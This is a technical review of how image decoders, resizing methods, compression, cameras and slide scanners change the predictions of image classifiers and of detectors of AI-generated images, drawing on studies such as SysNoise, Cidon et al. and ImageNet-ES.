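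Image libraries handle aliasing differently when they shrink a picture. Shocher reports that Pillow, JAX and PyTorch widen the filter when anti-aliasing is on, while scikit-image first blurs the picture with a Gaussian filter. OpenCV's cubic and Lanczos methods keep the filter width fixed however much they shrink the picture.

Preprocessing software also has to handle pictures that aren't square. It can squash them or pad them with a plain border, which is called letterboxing. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compares the two methods for a model that measures heads in ultrasound images. With the same images and trained models, the average error was 16.59 mm with letterboxing and 49.45 mm with squashing. Squashing made every measurement too small. The model outputs a length, so this comparison doesn't directly measure flips, but the same choice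 arises with image classifiers.

### Accuracy losses in SysNoise

*SysNoise* tests 26 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet photographs that NVIDIA's DALI library had decoded and resized. It changes one part of the system at a time. The tests use four decoders (DALI, Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and eleven resizing methods, six from Pillow and five from OpenCV. Another test changes the colour data by converting each picture to YUV and back with Huawei's software. Two others change the model itself, one by using lower-precision numbers and the other by using a different rule for the size of its pooling layers.

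The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points for six of the models. For resizing, it gives the average drop over the methods, with the worst drop in brackets.

| Model | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizing | Colour | 8-bit numbers in the model | Pooling rule | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.02 | 1.01 (2.05) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 4.97 |
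| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 | 1.12 | – | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers with 320 KB of memory, lost up to 9.31 points from resizing alone. Within a family of networks, larger models usually lost less. The transformers (ViT and Swin) were more sensitive to colour conversion than the convolutional networks, which lost at most 0.26 points from it.

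Most of these drops are too large to be chance. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, and if the predictions for 3% of them switched between right and wrong at random, accuracy would typically change by about 0.08 points. ResNet-50's loss of 0.09 points from colour conversion could therefore be chance, but its losses from decoding and resizing are too large for that. However, each figure comes from a single trained network.

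For ResNet-50, the average and the largest loss from changing the decoder are both 0.98 points, so the three alternatives to DALI must have caused almost the same loss. But in a later test on networks trained without DALI, Pillow and OpenCV were nearly interchangeable, and FFmpeg differed from both by about a point. Switching from DALI may therefore have changed something besides the inverse cosine transform.

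The effects differed in other tasks. In object detection, changing the decoder lowered the standard score (mean average precision) by at most 0.04 points, but the worst resizing method lowered it by up to 3.15. When models labelled every pixel of street scenes, no preprocessing change lowered their score by more than 0.06 points.

These figures are all accuracy drops, and *SysNoise* doesn't count flips. A drop of 0.98 points means 490 more photographs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so the flip rate is at least 0.98% and may be much higher.

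### Changes inside the model

The combined loss of 3.95 points for ResNet-50 overstates the effect of the input, because it includes the changes to the model. The pooling rule illustrates the difference. A pooling layer with input width W, window K, padding P and stride S produces an output of width

(W − K + 2P)/S + 1,

with the fraction rounded down or up. ResNet's pooling layer has W = 112, K = 3, P = 1 and S = 2, so the fraction is 55.5. Rounding down gives a width of 56 and rounding up gives 57. The second rule adds a row and a column to every feature map at that point, although the photograph is identical.

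For ResNet-50, the individual losses from the decoder, the worst resizing method and colour conversion add up to 2.76 points, and those from the two changes inside the model add up to 1.30. The total of 4.06 is close to the measured combined loss of 3.95, so about two thirds of the combined loss would come from the input. For MCUNet, almost all of the combined loss comes from the input, since the loss from 8-bit numbers is only 0.04 points.

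This split is only approximate because the effects interact. When *SysNoise* applied the changes to ResNet-50 one after another, 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by 1.09 points, compared with 0.06 alone. Resizing lowered it by 0.71 points, slightly less than its average when tested alone. Less precise arithmetic seems to make a network more sensitive to unfamiliar pixels.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, tested four network designs with three image decoders and seven resizing methods. Versions with quantised (low-precision) weights were more vulnerable to changes in this software than full-precision versions, and the vulnerability grew as the number of bits fell. Nearest-neighbour resizing did the most harm. A phone app usually combines low-precision weights with the phone's own image software, so a developer who tests the two separately may underestimate their joint effect.

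### Training for different software

Methods that help against other kinds of noise often failed against changes in preprocessing. *SysNoise* tests five training recipes that alter the training images, such as AugMix, which blends several edited copies of a picture. They made ResNet-50 less sensitive to changes in the decoder but more sensitive to changes in resizing, and none helped with every change.

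Adversarial training increased the loss for 80% of the types of change, most of all for decoders and resizing, although in PRBench it made correct predictions more stable under random noise. One possible reason is that resizing methods differ mainly at edges and corners. If adversarial training makes a network rely more on outlines, the network will depend more on the pixels that a new resizing method changes. In a separate comparison, though, adversarial training narrowed ResNet-50's spread of accuracy across software from 1.07 to 0.42 points, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 19.2 points.

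Test-time adaptation did worse still. TENT, one such method, adjusts a network during use to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from changing the decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points, and Swin-Tiny's from 0.18 to 7.32. Only the plain vision transformers improved, and only slightly, for colour conversion. *SysNoise* suggests that these shifts are too small for adaptation to help. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to TENT, because it measures every loss from the unadapted network's accuracy and so includes any accuracy that TENT loses on unchanged images.

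Training on a mixture of software, by picking a decoder or resizing method at random at each step, worked much better. A ResNet-50 trained only on images decoded with Pillow scored 76.43% with Pillow, 76.43% with OpenCV and 75.31% with FFmpeg, and the standard deviation across the three was 0.65 points. After mixed training, the scores were 76.53%, 76.52% and 76.41%, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.07 points without lowering accuracy with Pillow.

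For resizing, the standard deviation across six methods fell from 2.02 to 0.27 points. The table shows accuracy with four of the six:

| Training images resized with | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV cubic | Standard deviation over six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 2.02 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.1% | 0.46 |
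| Random mixture | 76.2% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 0.27 |

The network trained on smooth, anti-aliased pictures lost 4.4 points of accuracy on jagged ones, while the network trained on jagged pictures lost only 1.1 points on smooth ones. A developer who can train with only one preprocessing method may therefore get more stable accuracy from the one that produces jagged pictures.

These tests used the same decoders and resizing methods as the mixed training, so they don't measure how well the network would perform with software that wasn't used in training. Many predictions can also flip when the software changes, even if accuracy stays nearly the same.

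### Resizing in one step or several

Shocher directly measured changes in classifier predictions. A photograph is often shrunk more than once, for example when a platform stores a smaller copy and a classifier shrinks that copy again. Ideally, halving a picture twice would give the same result as reducing it to a quarter in one step, but with most software it doesn't.

Halving an image's width twice can blur it more than reducing it to a quarter in one step, depending on the filter. Suppose the original camera blurs the scene with a Gaussian of variance κ, measured in squared pixels. To imitate a picture taken at scale s, the software must add a variance of (1/s² − 1)κ, because the original already contains κ. The usual anti-aliasing rule stretches the filter, which adds κ/s². With the correct rule, the first halving adds 3κ. The second also adds 3κ in its own pixels, which are twice as wide,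 so it contributes 12κ in the original units. The total is 15κ, the same as a single reduction to a quarter of the width. With the stretched filter, two halvings add 4κ + 16κ = 20κ, while a single reduction adds 16κ.

For the classification test, Shocher cropped 50 photographed scenes to 2,047 by 2,047 pixels and reduced each to 255 by 255 twice, once directly and once in five steps with the same method. The software kept decimal values throughout, so rounding did not affect the results. Two small networks classified three overlapping crops of each resized picture. For comparison, Shocher added white noise (independent noise in every pixel) to the directly resized picture, with the same RMS as the difference between the two resized versions.

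| Method | ResNet-18, five steps | ResNet-18, equal noise | MobileNetV3, five steps | MobileNetV3, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 37.6% |
| scikit-image linear | 15.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 37.6% |
| OpenCV area | 20.7% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 48.9% |
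| OpenCV Lanczos-4 | 30.0% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 48.4% |
| scikit-image cubic | 34.0% | 49.6% | 44.0% | 55.1% |

Resizing images in five steps instead of one changed between 2% and 34% of ResNet-18's predictions, depending on the library and method. Shocher's own resizing rules, which follow the correct blur calculation for an assumed camera, changed no predictions.

In every row, white noise with the same RMS as the resizing difference caused at least as many flips. The methods ranked in almost the same order under both. This supports using additive noise as a rough, slightly pessimistic substitute for resizing differences, provided the developer first measures how large those differences are.

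The sample is small, however. The lowest rate, 2%, is three crops out of 150, which could all come from one scene. If the three crops of a scene always flipped together, the margin of error on the 34% figure would be about 13 points. For ResNet-18, the 95% interval for the gap between resizing and noise excludes zero for only three of the eight methods. The test's five successive reductions are also more than most photographs go through. The test compares each library with itself, so it doesn't measure the flip rate for switching from Pillow to OpenCV.

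The results for adversarial training show that tests with random noise are less reliable for choosing remedies. A developer who chose a training method by its results on white noise could get a model that is less robust to a software change.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

The object classifiers above recognize objects that remain visible after resizing. Detectors of AI-generated images often depend on faint traces in individual pixels, which viewers can't see and resizing can remove.

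Researchers often evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a detector that passes each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Many generators produce their pictures with such a network, so passing those pictures through one again should change them little. Zhou and Wang prepared the pictures in two ways. One was to resize the shorter side to 512 pixels and crop the centre. The other was to crop the centre, to at most 512 pixels, without resizing.

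Zhou and Wang compared 100 images from each of seven generators with 800 real photographs. For BigGAN images, the AUROC fell from 0.911 with resizing to 0.528 without it, which is close to guessing. For Midjourney images, it rose from 0.834 to 0.989. The overall AUROC fell only from 0.825 to 0.785 because the gains and losses partly cancelled. With samples of this size, an AUROC near 0.5 would vary by about 0.03 by chance, far less than the change for BigGAN.

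This was a larger change than swapping one interpolation method for another. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the BigGAN images in this collection are only 128 pixels wide, so the first method enlarged them fourfold. The Midjourney images are 1,024 pixels wide, and the first method halved them. In Pandey's tests, shrinking the Midjourney images to 256 pixels lowered the AUROC of a related score from 0.99 to 0.73.

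File formats can also distort such tests. In the collection Zhou and Wang used, the real photographs were JPEG files and the generated images were PNG files, which lose no detail. One version of the detector appeared to improve from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy compression. When Zhou and Wang first saved all the images as high-quality JPEG files, the gain halved, and nearly all that remained came from BigGAN images.

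Pandey separated the effect of processing from such shortcuts. In Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web, all 14,863 real pictures are 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. A rule based on width alone therefore detects all but one of the generated images. Pandey resized the generated images to remove this clue, then measured how much processing alone hurts detection by building a control set with the same amount of resizing and the same JPEG compression but the original proportions and content.

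One extra resize and JPEG save lowered detection rates for generated images by about 6 to 11 percentage points, with the threshold set to flag 5% of real pictures. SimLBR, which relies more on a picture's content, lost 5.8 points, and Pandey's autoencoder-based detector lost 11.0.

The contrast was greater on three generators whose images had not gone through the web. Shrinking the pictures to three quarters of their size and saving them as JPEG lowered the same autoencoder-based detector's score by 19.0 points, and enlarging them by half lowered it by 24.5. SimLBR stayed between 87% and 92% throughout. Processing also raised false alarms. When Pandey kept the old threshold, the autoencoder-based detectors flagged 15 to 19% of recompressed real photographs instead of 5%.

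These detectors look for an extremely specific trace. The image generator SDXL has two slightly different versions of its autoencoder. In Pandey's test, using the version that matched the images caught all of them, while using the other caught 7%.

### Why fine detail is different

A simple detector shows why the theory of random noise gives no protection here. Suppose a generator leaves a checkerboard pattern of +0.5 and −0.5 levels across all 150,528 values of an image. The detector multiplies each value by the sign of the pattern at that position and adds up the results. If we ignore the image's own content, a generated image scores about 75,000 and a real one scores zero, so a sensible threshold is 37,600.

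Independent noise with a standard deviation of 9.2 levels, as large as 3-bit rounding error, is 18 times stronger than the pattern. But the resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of only about 9.2 × 388 ≈ 3,600. The threshold is more than ten times that far away, so the full √d advantage applies. If software instead averages each block of 2 by 2 pixels and then enlarges the result, the checkerboard cancels out within every block and the score falls to zero, even though removing the checkerboard changes each value by only 0.5 levels.

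The averaging defeats the detector because the error it introduces is the pattern with its sign reversed, which cancels the pattern. This is nearly the worst possible change for the detector, even though no attacker chose it. Any program that smooths fine detail removes the evidence in the same way from every picture, whatever its resolution. The same smoothing is mostly harmless to an object classifier, because the outline of a dog extends over many blocks.

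Training on processed images helped Pandey's detector only partly. After retraining on randomly resized and recompressed pictures, it caught 85.3% of the enlarged images, up from 72.9%, but its score on Chameleon's web images fell slightly, from 49.2% to 48.1%. Training on images processed by different programs can teach a network to ignore the differences between those programs, but can't recover a trace that a program has erased.

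General-purpose image models also pick up signs of processing. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. From these features alone, a simple linear classifier could often identify how software had processed the picture. With some encoders trained on images and captions, it picked the correct JPEG setting out of six more than 80% of the time. The interpolation method was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was well above the 25% expected from guessing.

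Ramos and colleagues then classified pictures by finding the most similar training images. The encoders produced more similar representations for pictures with the same processing. This improved accuracy when images of the correct class shared the test picture's processing, and reduced it when images of other classes did. If most training photographs of one skin disease came through one hospital's software, a model could partly learn to recognise the software. Changing the decoder would then remove a clue the model relied on, much as it does for a detector of generated images.

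### Changed defaults in common libraries

A developer may swap the preprocessing software unintentionally by installing an update. Torchvision, the image library for the neural network framework PyTorch, always anti-aliased images in Pillow's format, but it used to anti-alias tensors, the arrays that neural networks use, only if the developer asked for it. According to PyTorch's *Resize* documentation page, the default changed in version 0.17, so torchvision now anti-aliases both by default in bilinear and bicubic resizing.

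For the fence above, this update changes the output of bilinear resizing on a tensor from 200 and 120 to 143 and 143, even though the developer's code stays the same. *SysNoise* gives an idea of the effect on accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's anti-aliased bilinear method scored 76.6% when tested with that method and 75.3% when tested with OpenCV's bilinear method, which does not anti-alias.

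Before the change, the mismatch could appear within one version of the library. In the forum thread *Resize is not consistent with the new torchvision `read_image`*, a developer describes a model that was trained on images loaded with Pillow and gave strange results when torchvision loaded the images as tensors. Later updates have narrowed some gaps. For example, TorchVision 0.27 added Lanczos resizing on CPUs, and its release notes describe the results as equivalent to Pillow's.

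Hugging Face, which distributes thousands of trained models, made a similar switch. Its Transformers library includes image processors, which, according to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, should make a picture "exactly like the images a model was pretrained on". Many processors long had a slow and a fast version. According to a warning quoted in the forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor?*, version 4.52 would use the fast one by default, even for models saved with the slow one, and this would cause "minor differences in outputs". *Transformers v5* then announced that only the fast version would remain, running on torchvision. The current documentation, *Image Processor*, lists torchvision as the default.

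A reply in the forum thread *What is ViTImageProcessor doing?* explains that resizing algorithms in different frameworks do not correspond one to one. The library imports models from several frameworks, so it can't always reproduce the resizing used to train a model.

Small mismatches are hard to notice because the program runs without an error and most predictions still look reasonable. Chen, Lowe and Zinn (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification*, report that a difference between training and deployment "had silently hurt earlier versions" of their font classifier. They fixed it by packaging the preprocessing with the model, so every prediction uses the same preprocessing code. A developer can also save a few test pictures with the exact pixel values the training software produced, then check after each update that the preprocessing still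 produces those values.

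## Measurements on phones and cameras

Tests on stored files leave out the sensor, the lens and the camera's processing. To include them, researchers photograph the same scene with several devices and run the same classifier on all the pictures.

### Five phones in front of a screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, describe the first systematic experiment of this kind. They mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 and a Motorola Moto G5) facing a monitor and drew thick curtains to keep outside light out of the room. The monitor showed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks from a collection of 1,537, and an app on each phone photographed them from five angles.

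Cidon and colleagues classified every photograph with the same weights of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones and trained on ImageNet. They checked the labels by hand and accepted overlapping ones, such as "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other, which comparing accuracy alone would not show.

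### Instability and the number of devices

Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. Unlike the flip rate, it ignores changes from one wrong label to another, because it is hard to say which of two wrong labels is worse. With accuracy around 60% and instability around 15%, roughly 30% of the pictures must have been wrong on all five phones. The labels on these pictures could change from phone to phone without affecting the instability.

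Instability also depends on the number of devices tested, since adding a phone can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The flip rate compares just two versions. Five phones form ten pairs. If one phone differs from the other four on a picture, four pairs disagree, and if two differ from the other three, six pairs disagree. An instability of 15% across five phones therefore means that an average pair disagrees on 6 to 9% of the pictures, with one phone right and the other wrong.

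### Separating the causes

The next tests changed one step at a time. To test compression and image processing, Cidon and colleagues converted raw photographs from the Samsung and the iPhone on a computer. The last column of the table shows each result converted to a figure for an average pair of versions, so that the rows are comparable.

| What changed | Versions | Accuracy | Instability | Average pair |
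|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 | 59–64% | 14–17% | 6–10% |
| JPEG quality: 100, 85 or 50 | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| File format: JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% | 5–6% |
| Raw conversion: ImageMagick or Photoshop | 2 | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | – | 0.64% | 0.4% |

Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 reduced the average file size from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes and raised accuracy by half a percentage point, but 7.6% of the pictures were classified correctly at one setting and incorrectly at another. In the raw-conversion test, about 9.5% of the pictures were classified correctly only when converted with ImageMagick, and 4.7% only when converted with Photoshop.

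For the processor test, five other phones classified the same stored pictures. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave identical predictions and confidence scores. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones also matched one another, but differed from the first two. The two groups decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. With PNG files the instability disappeared, so the cause was the decoder, not the processor's arithmetic. A phone that runs the network at lower precision on a special chip could still give different results.

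Cidon and colleagues conclude that most of the instability between phones comes from how the phones process images. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it relies on ImageMagick and Photoshop, which are a poor stand-in for the image processors in two phones. Switching between the two programs changed predictions more often than switching between an average pair of phones.

In a more direct test, the Samsung and the iPhone saved raw files, and ImageMagick converted both sets in the same way. This reduced instability by only 11.5% of its original value. If differences in processing were the main cause, using the same conversion should have reduced it much more. Cidon and colleagues suggest that phones may already process a picture before saving it as "raw". Differences in sensors, lenses and the phones' exact positions may also explain some of the remaining instability.

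### Repeated shots and low confidence

A classifier can give different labels to two nearly identical photos from the same phone. The Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle within seconds, and nobody touched the phone between shots. MobileNetV2 labelled the first photo "bubble" and the second "water bottle", although only scattered pixels differed by more than 5%. Sensor noise is the likely cause, but flicker from a screen could have a similar effect.

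This example doesn't show how often such changes happen. Cidon and colleagues found that instability was much lower within one phone than between phones, even when the angle changed between photographs. Fixed differences between phones therefore seem to matter more than random noise.

Most unstable pictures had low confidence scores, and the scores were almost the same whether the label was right or wrong. This fits the theory that most flips come from inputs near the decision boundary. A smaller group had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. Small noise near the boundary can't easily explain these cases, and a confidence threshold would miss them whenever the confident answer was wrong.

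### Stability training

Stability training teaches a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same picture. If x is the original, x′ the changed version and θ the network's weights, the training loss is

L(x, x′, θ) = L₀(x, θ) + α·Lₛ(x, x′, θ).

L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, Lₛ penalises differences between the two outputs, and α sets the balance. Cidon and colleagues tried two forms of Lₛ. One is the Euclidean distance between the features that enter the network's last layer. The other is the relative entropy of the predicted probabilities,

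Lₛ = Σ P(y|x) · ln(P(y|x) / P(y|x′)), summed over the classes y.

The penalty is zero when the probabilities match. It is 0.08 if they change from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, and 1.76 if they change from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%.

They trained on Samsung photographs and measured instability between the Samsung and the iPhone:

| Source of the changed version x′ | Feature distance | Relative entropy |
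|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Random changes to colour, contrast, brightness and JPEG quality | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| iPhone photographs, ten per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Matching iPhone photographs | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The best result, 3.91%, is 46% lower than the result with ordinary fine-tuning. Cidon and colleagues report a reduction of about 75%, but they seem to be comparing 3.91% with the roughly 15% in the first experiment, which used five phones and a network without fine-tuning.

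The percentages in the table move in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests a test set of about 332 pictures. On that basis, 3.91% would be 13 unstable pictures and 7.22% would be 24. The comparison supports stability training in general but is not enough to rank the versions reliably. Matching iPhone photographs worked best with one penalty and hardly helped with the other. Random colour changes are the most practical choice, because a developer doesn't need photographs from every new phone.

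Counting a prediction as correct if the right label is among the top three raised accuracy and reduced instability, each by about 30%. This criterion suits a search tool that offers several suggestions, but not an alarm that must either sound or stay silent.

All these results come from one network, introduced in 2018, and five kinds of object. A more accurate network would probably have fewer pictures near its decision boundary and lower instability. A screen also emits light and has a pixel grid, which two cameras may record differently. The 14 to 17% figure is therefore not an estimate for current models classifying photos of real objects taken with current phones.

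### Changes in exposure and lighting

Researchers have tested more models on newer datasets, which vary the camera settings on purpose. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES from 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures on a screen. They varied the room light, shutter speed, aperture and ISO, which sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. They also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure.

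Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, added ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of 1,000 printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. They also tested a method called Lens, which photographs a scene at 27 settings and keeps the shot with the highest confidence score. The table gives accuracy for five of their twelve models:

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, Lens |
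|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2% | 51.8% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 45.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 85.3% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

ResNet-50 lost 54 percentage points of accuracy when a camera with automatic exposure photographed the pictures on a screen. At least 54% of its predictions must have changed, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change. DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion parameters, lost 10 points on the screen but 32 on the prints.

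These losses are much larger than those from changing a decoder, and they include pictures so dark or overexposed that detail is missing. The screen may also have affected automatic exposure, since a camera that measures the light from a whole dark room may overexpose a bright screen. Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting on the screen (59.8% against 65.6% over all twelve models), but better on the prints (34.2% against 21.4%).

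Training that improved accuracy on artificial corruptions did not always improve it on real photographs. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with two strong methods for altering training images, DeepAugment and AugMix. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C but fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%, on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. In a separate comparison, replacing half the training images with real camera shots raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. Under automatic exposure, a ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods and a larger training set reached 53.3%, compared with 32.2% for the standard ResNet-50, though the extra data may explain that gain.

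Adapting the network after taking the picture gave mixed results. TENT, which had increased the accuracy losses from new decoders, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs from 39.2% to 32.0% but raised it on the prints from 13.1% to 16.0%. Lens reached 73.8% on the screen photographs and 34.6% on the prints, but its 27 shots take 2.41 seconds, so the scene must stay still. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds and barely lowered accuracy on the screen photographs, but accuracy on the prints fell to 25.1%.

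The shot with the most confident prediction can still be misclassified. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead select several shots whose internal features resemble those of ordinary pictures, and take a vote among the predictions. CLIP scored 87.6% on the original pictures, but with automatic exposure it scored 49.0% on the screen and 37.7% on the prints. Voting raised these scores to 87.9% and 67.3%, compared with 82.5% and 61.1% for CLIP with Lens. Editing the brightness and colour of a single automatic shot didn't help, because software can't restore detail that the sensor didn't record.

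### Traces of the camera in image features

A camera also leaves traces that affect which pictures a network treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with information about the camera, and covered the central 95% of each picture so that its subject could not reveal the camera. They then used a linear classifier to identify the camera's maker, out of nine, from an encoder's features. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on images and captions, and over 30% with some, compared with 11% by guessing.

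They then photographed 730 scenes twice, usually once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether each encoder could find the matching picture. Some encoders almost always succeeded when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the query, but success could fall below 85% when those pictures came from the same type. In the failed searches, the encoder placed a different scene from a similar camera closer to the query than the same scene from another camera.

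This is a search task, so it doesn't measure a flip rate for classifiers. Adding colour changes, greyscale and blur during training greatly reduced traces of software processing but reduced camera traces less consistently.

Detectors of AI-generated images may be especially sensitive to unfamiliar cameras. *Deepfakes* (2025) tested several detectors on a few dozen raw photographs from two iPhone models, and most became much less accurate at recognising the photographs as real. The file type could explain part of this, since researchers usually train detectors on compressed web images rather than raw files.

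### Microscope slides on several scanners

Pathology allows closely matched comparisons, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several machines. In *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts from a lung-cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Doctors could use it to decide which patients to send for genetic testing first.

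Researchers scanned 323 slides on six scanners. Predictions from five of the six were consistent for 90.4% of the slides, so predictions varied between scanners for at least 9.6%, and for more if the sixth scanner's predictions differed on any of the rest. Changing the magnification on one scanner flipped 7.1% of the predictions. In a second group of 101 slides, predictions from two scanners differed on 8.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16%.

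These flips occurred even though the developers had trained the model on slides from at least five scanners and combined several networks to make it more robust. The model has only two possible answers, so every flip is a change between right and wrong, and instability equals the flip rate for any two scanners.

Many medical studies report only the AUROC, which can hide such flips. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports AUROCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for another EGFR model on three scanners. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the slides. If a new scanner raised every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.5, every slide that had scored between 0.4 and 0.5 would become positive.

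Recent studies of rescanned slides find shifts of this kind. According to *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), the AUROC stays largely stable while the predicted probabilities change, so a fixed threshold detects a different share of cases. A hospital that changes scanners may need a new threshold even if the AUROC stays the same. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) finds that neither a model's size nor the scale of its pretraining reliably predicts how robust it is.

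Ryu, Song and colleagues (*SCORPION*, 2025) show why it matters to compare scanners on the same tissue. They scanned 480 tissue regions from 48 slides on five scanners. When they plotted all the images together, the scanners' colours and features overlapped heavily because tissue varies so much. Clear differences between the scanners appeared when they compared each image with a reference scanner's image of the same region.

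They also measured how closely a network's outlines of cancerous tissue agreed between scanners, using the Dice score. This is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 100%. A standard network's score averaged 84.9% over the ten pairs of scanners and was 75.6% for the worst pair. Training with altered colours and a consistency penalty, much like stability training, raised these to 90.3% and 85.4%. Accuracy on a separate test set also rose, from 80.0% to 82.1%.

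Too strong a penalty made the network less accurate, because it could keep the penalty low by giving the same uninformative answer for every version. A classifier that always gives the same label is perfectly stable, so a developer has to check both stability and accuracy.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) finds that, in some pathology models, changing the scanner shifts the features of different tissue samples by a similar amount in a similar direction. Fine-tuning raised a score for matching the same tissue across scanners from about 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

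Sensitivity to the scanner varies between models and tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* trained sarcoma classifiers on slides from one of three scanners and tested them on slides from an Aperio scanner. Classifiers built on four pretrained models, including Virchow and PRISM, lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed, while those built on TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports a model that outlined tumours almost equally well on five scanners, with average Dice scores between 82.9% and 84.6%. These scores measure how well the outlines match a reference, but not how well outlines from different scanners match each other.

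Radiology shows similar variation. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that changing the scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 comparisons. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and smallest for CT. The suggested reason is that image features depend more on scanner settings in some imaging techniques than in others.

### Phones outside the laboratory

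Field studies often compare phones that photographed different objects, which makes the phone's effect hard to isolate. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) covers 13 kinds of waste photographed with two phones. For 11 of them, accuracy on the two phones' photos differed by at most 3.6 points. For mango and potato peel it differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points, but one phone had photographed all the hardest items. The study therefore attributes these larger differences to the items rather than the phone.

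*Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a paper on measuring how cloudy water is, recommends photographing the same samples with each phone. It also states that a correction for a new phone needs testing on samples that weren't used to set it.

*An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* (Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues, 2026) compared phones on the same objects. The app reads rapid tests for diseases such as malaria and COVID-19, in which coloured bands show the result. An outline on the phone's screen helps the user align the test, and the software crops the picture to the bands. The training images came from more than 20 phone models in varied lighting.

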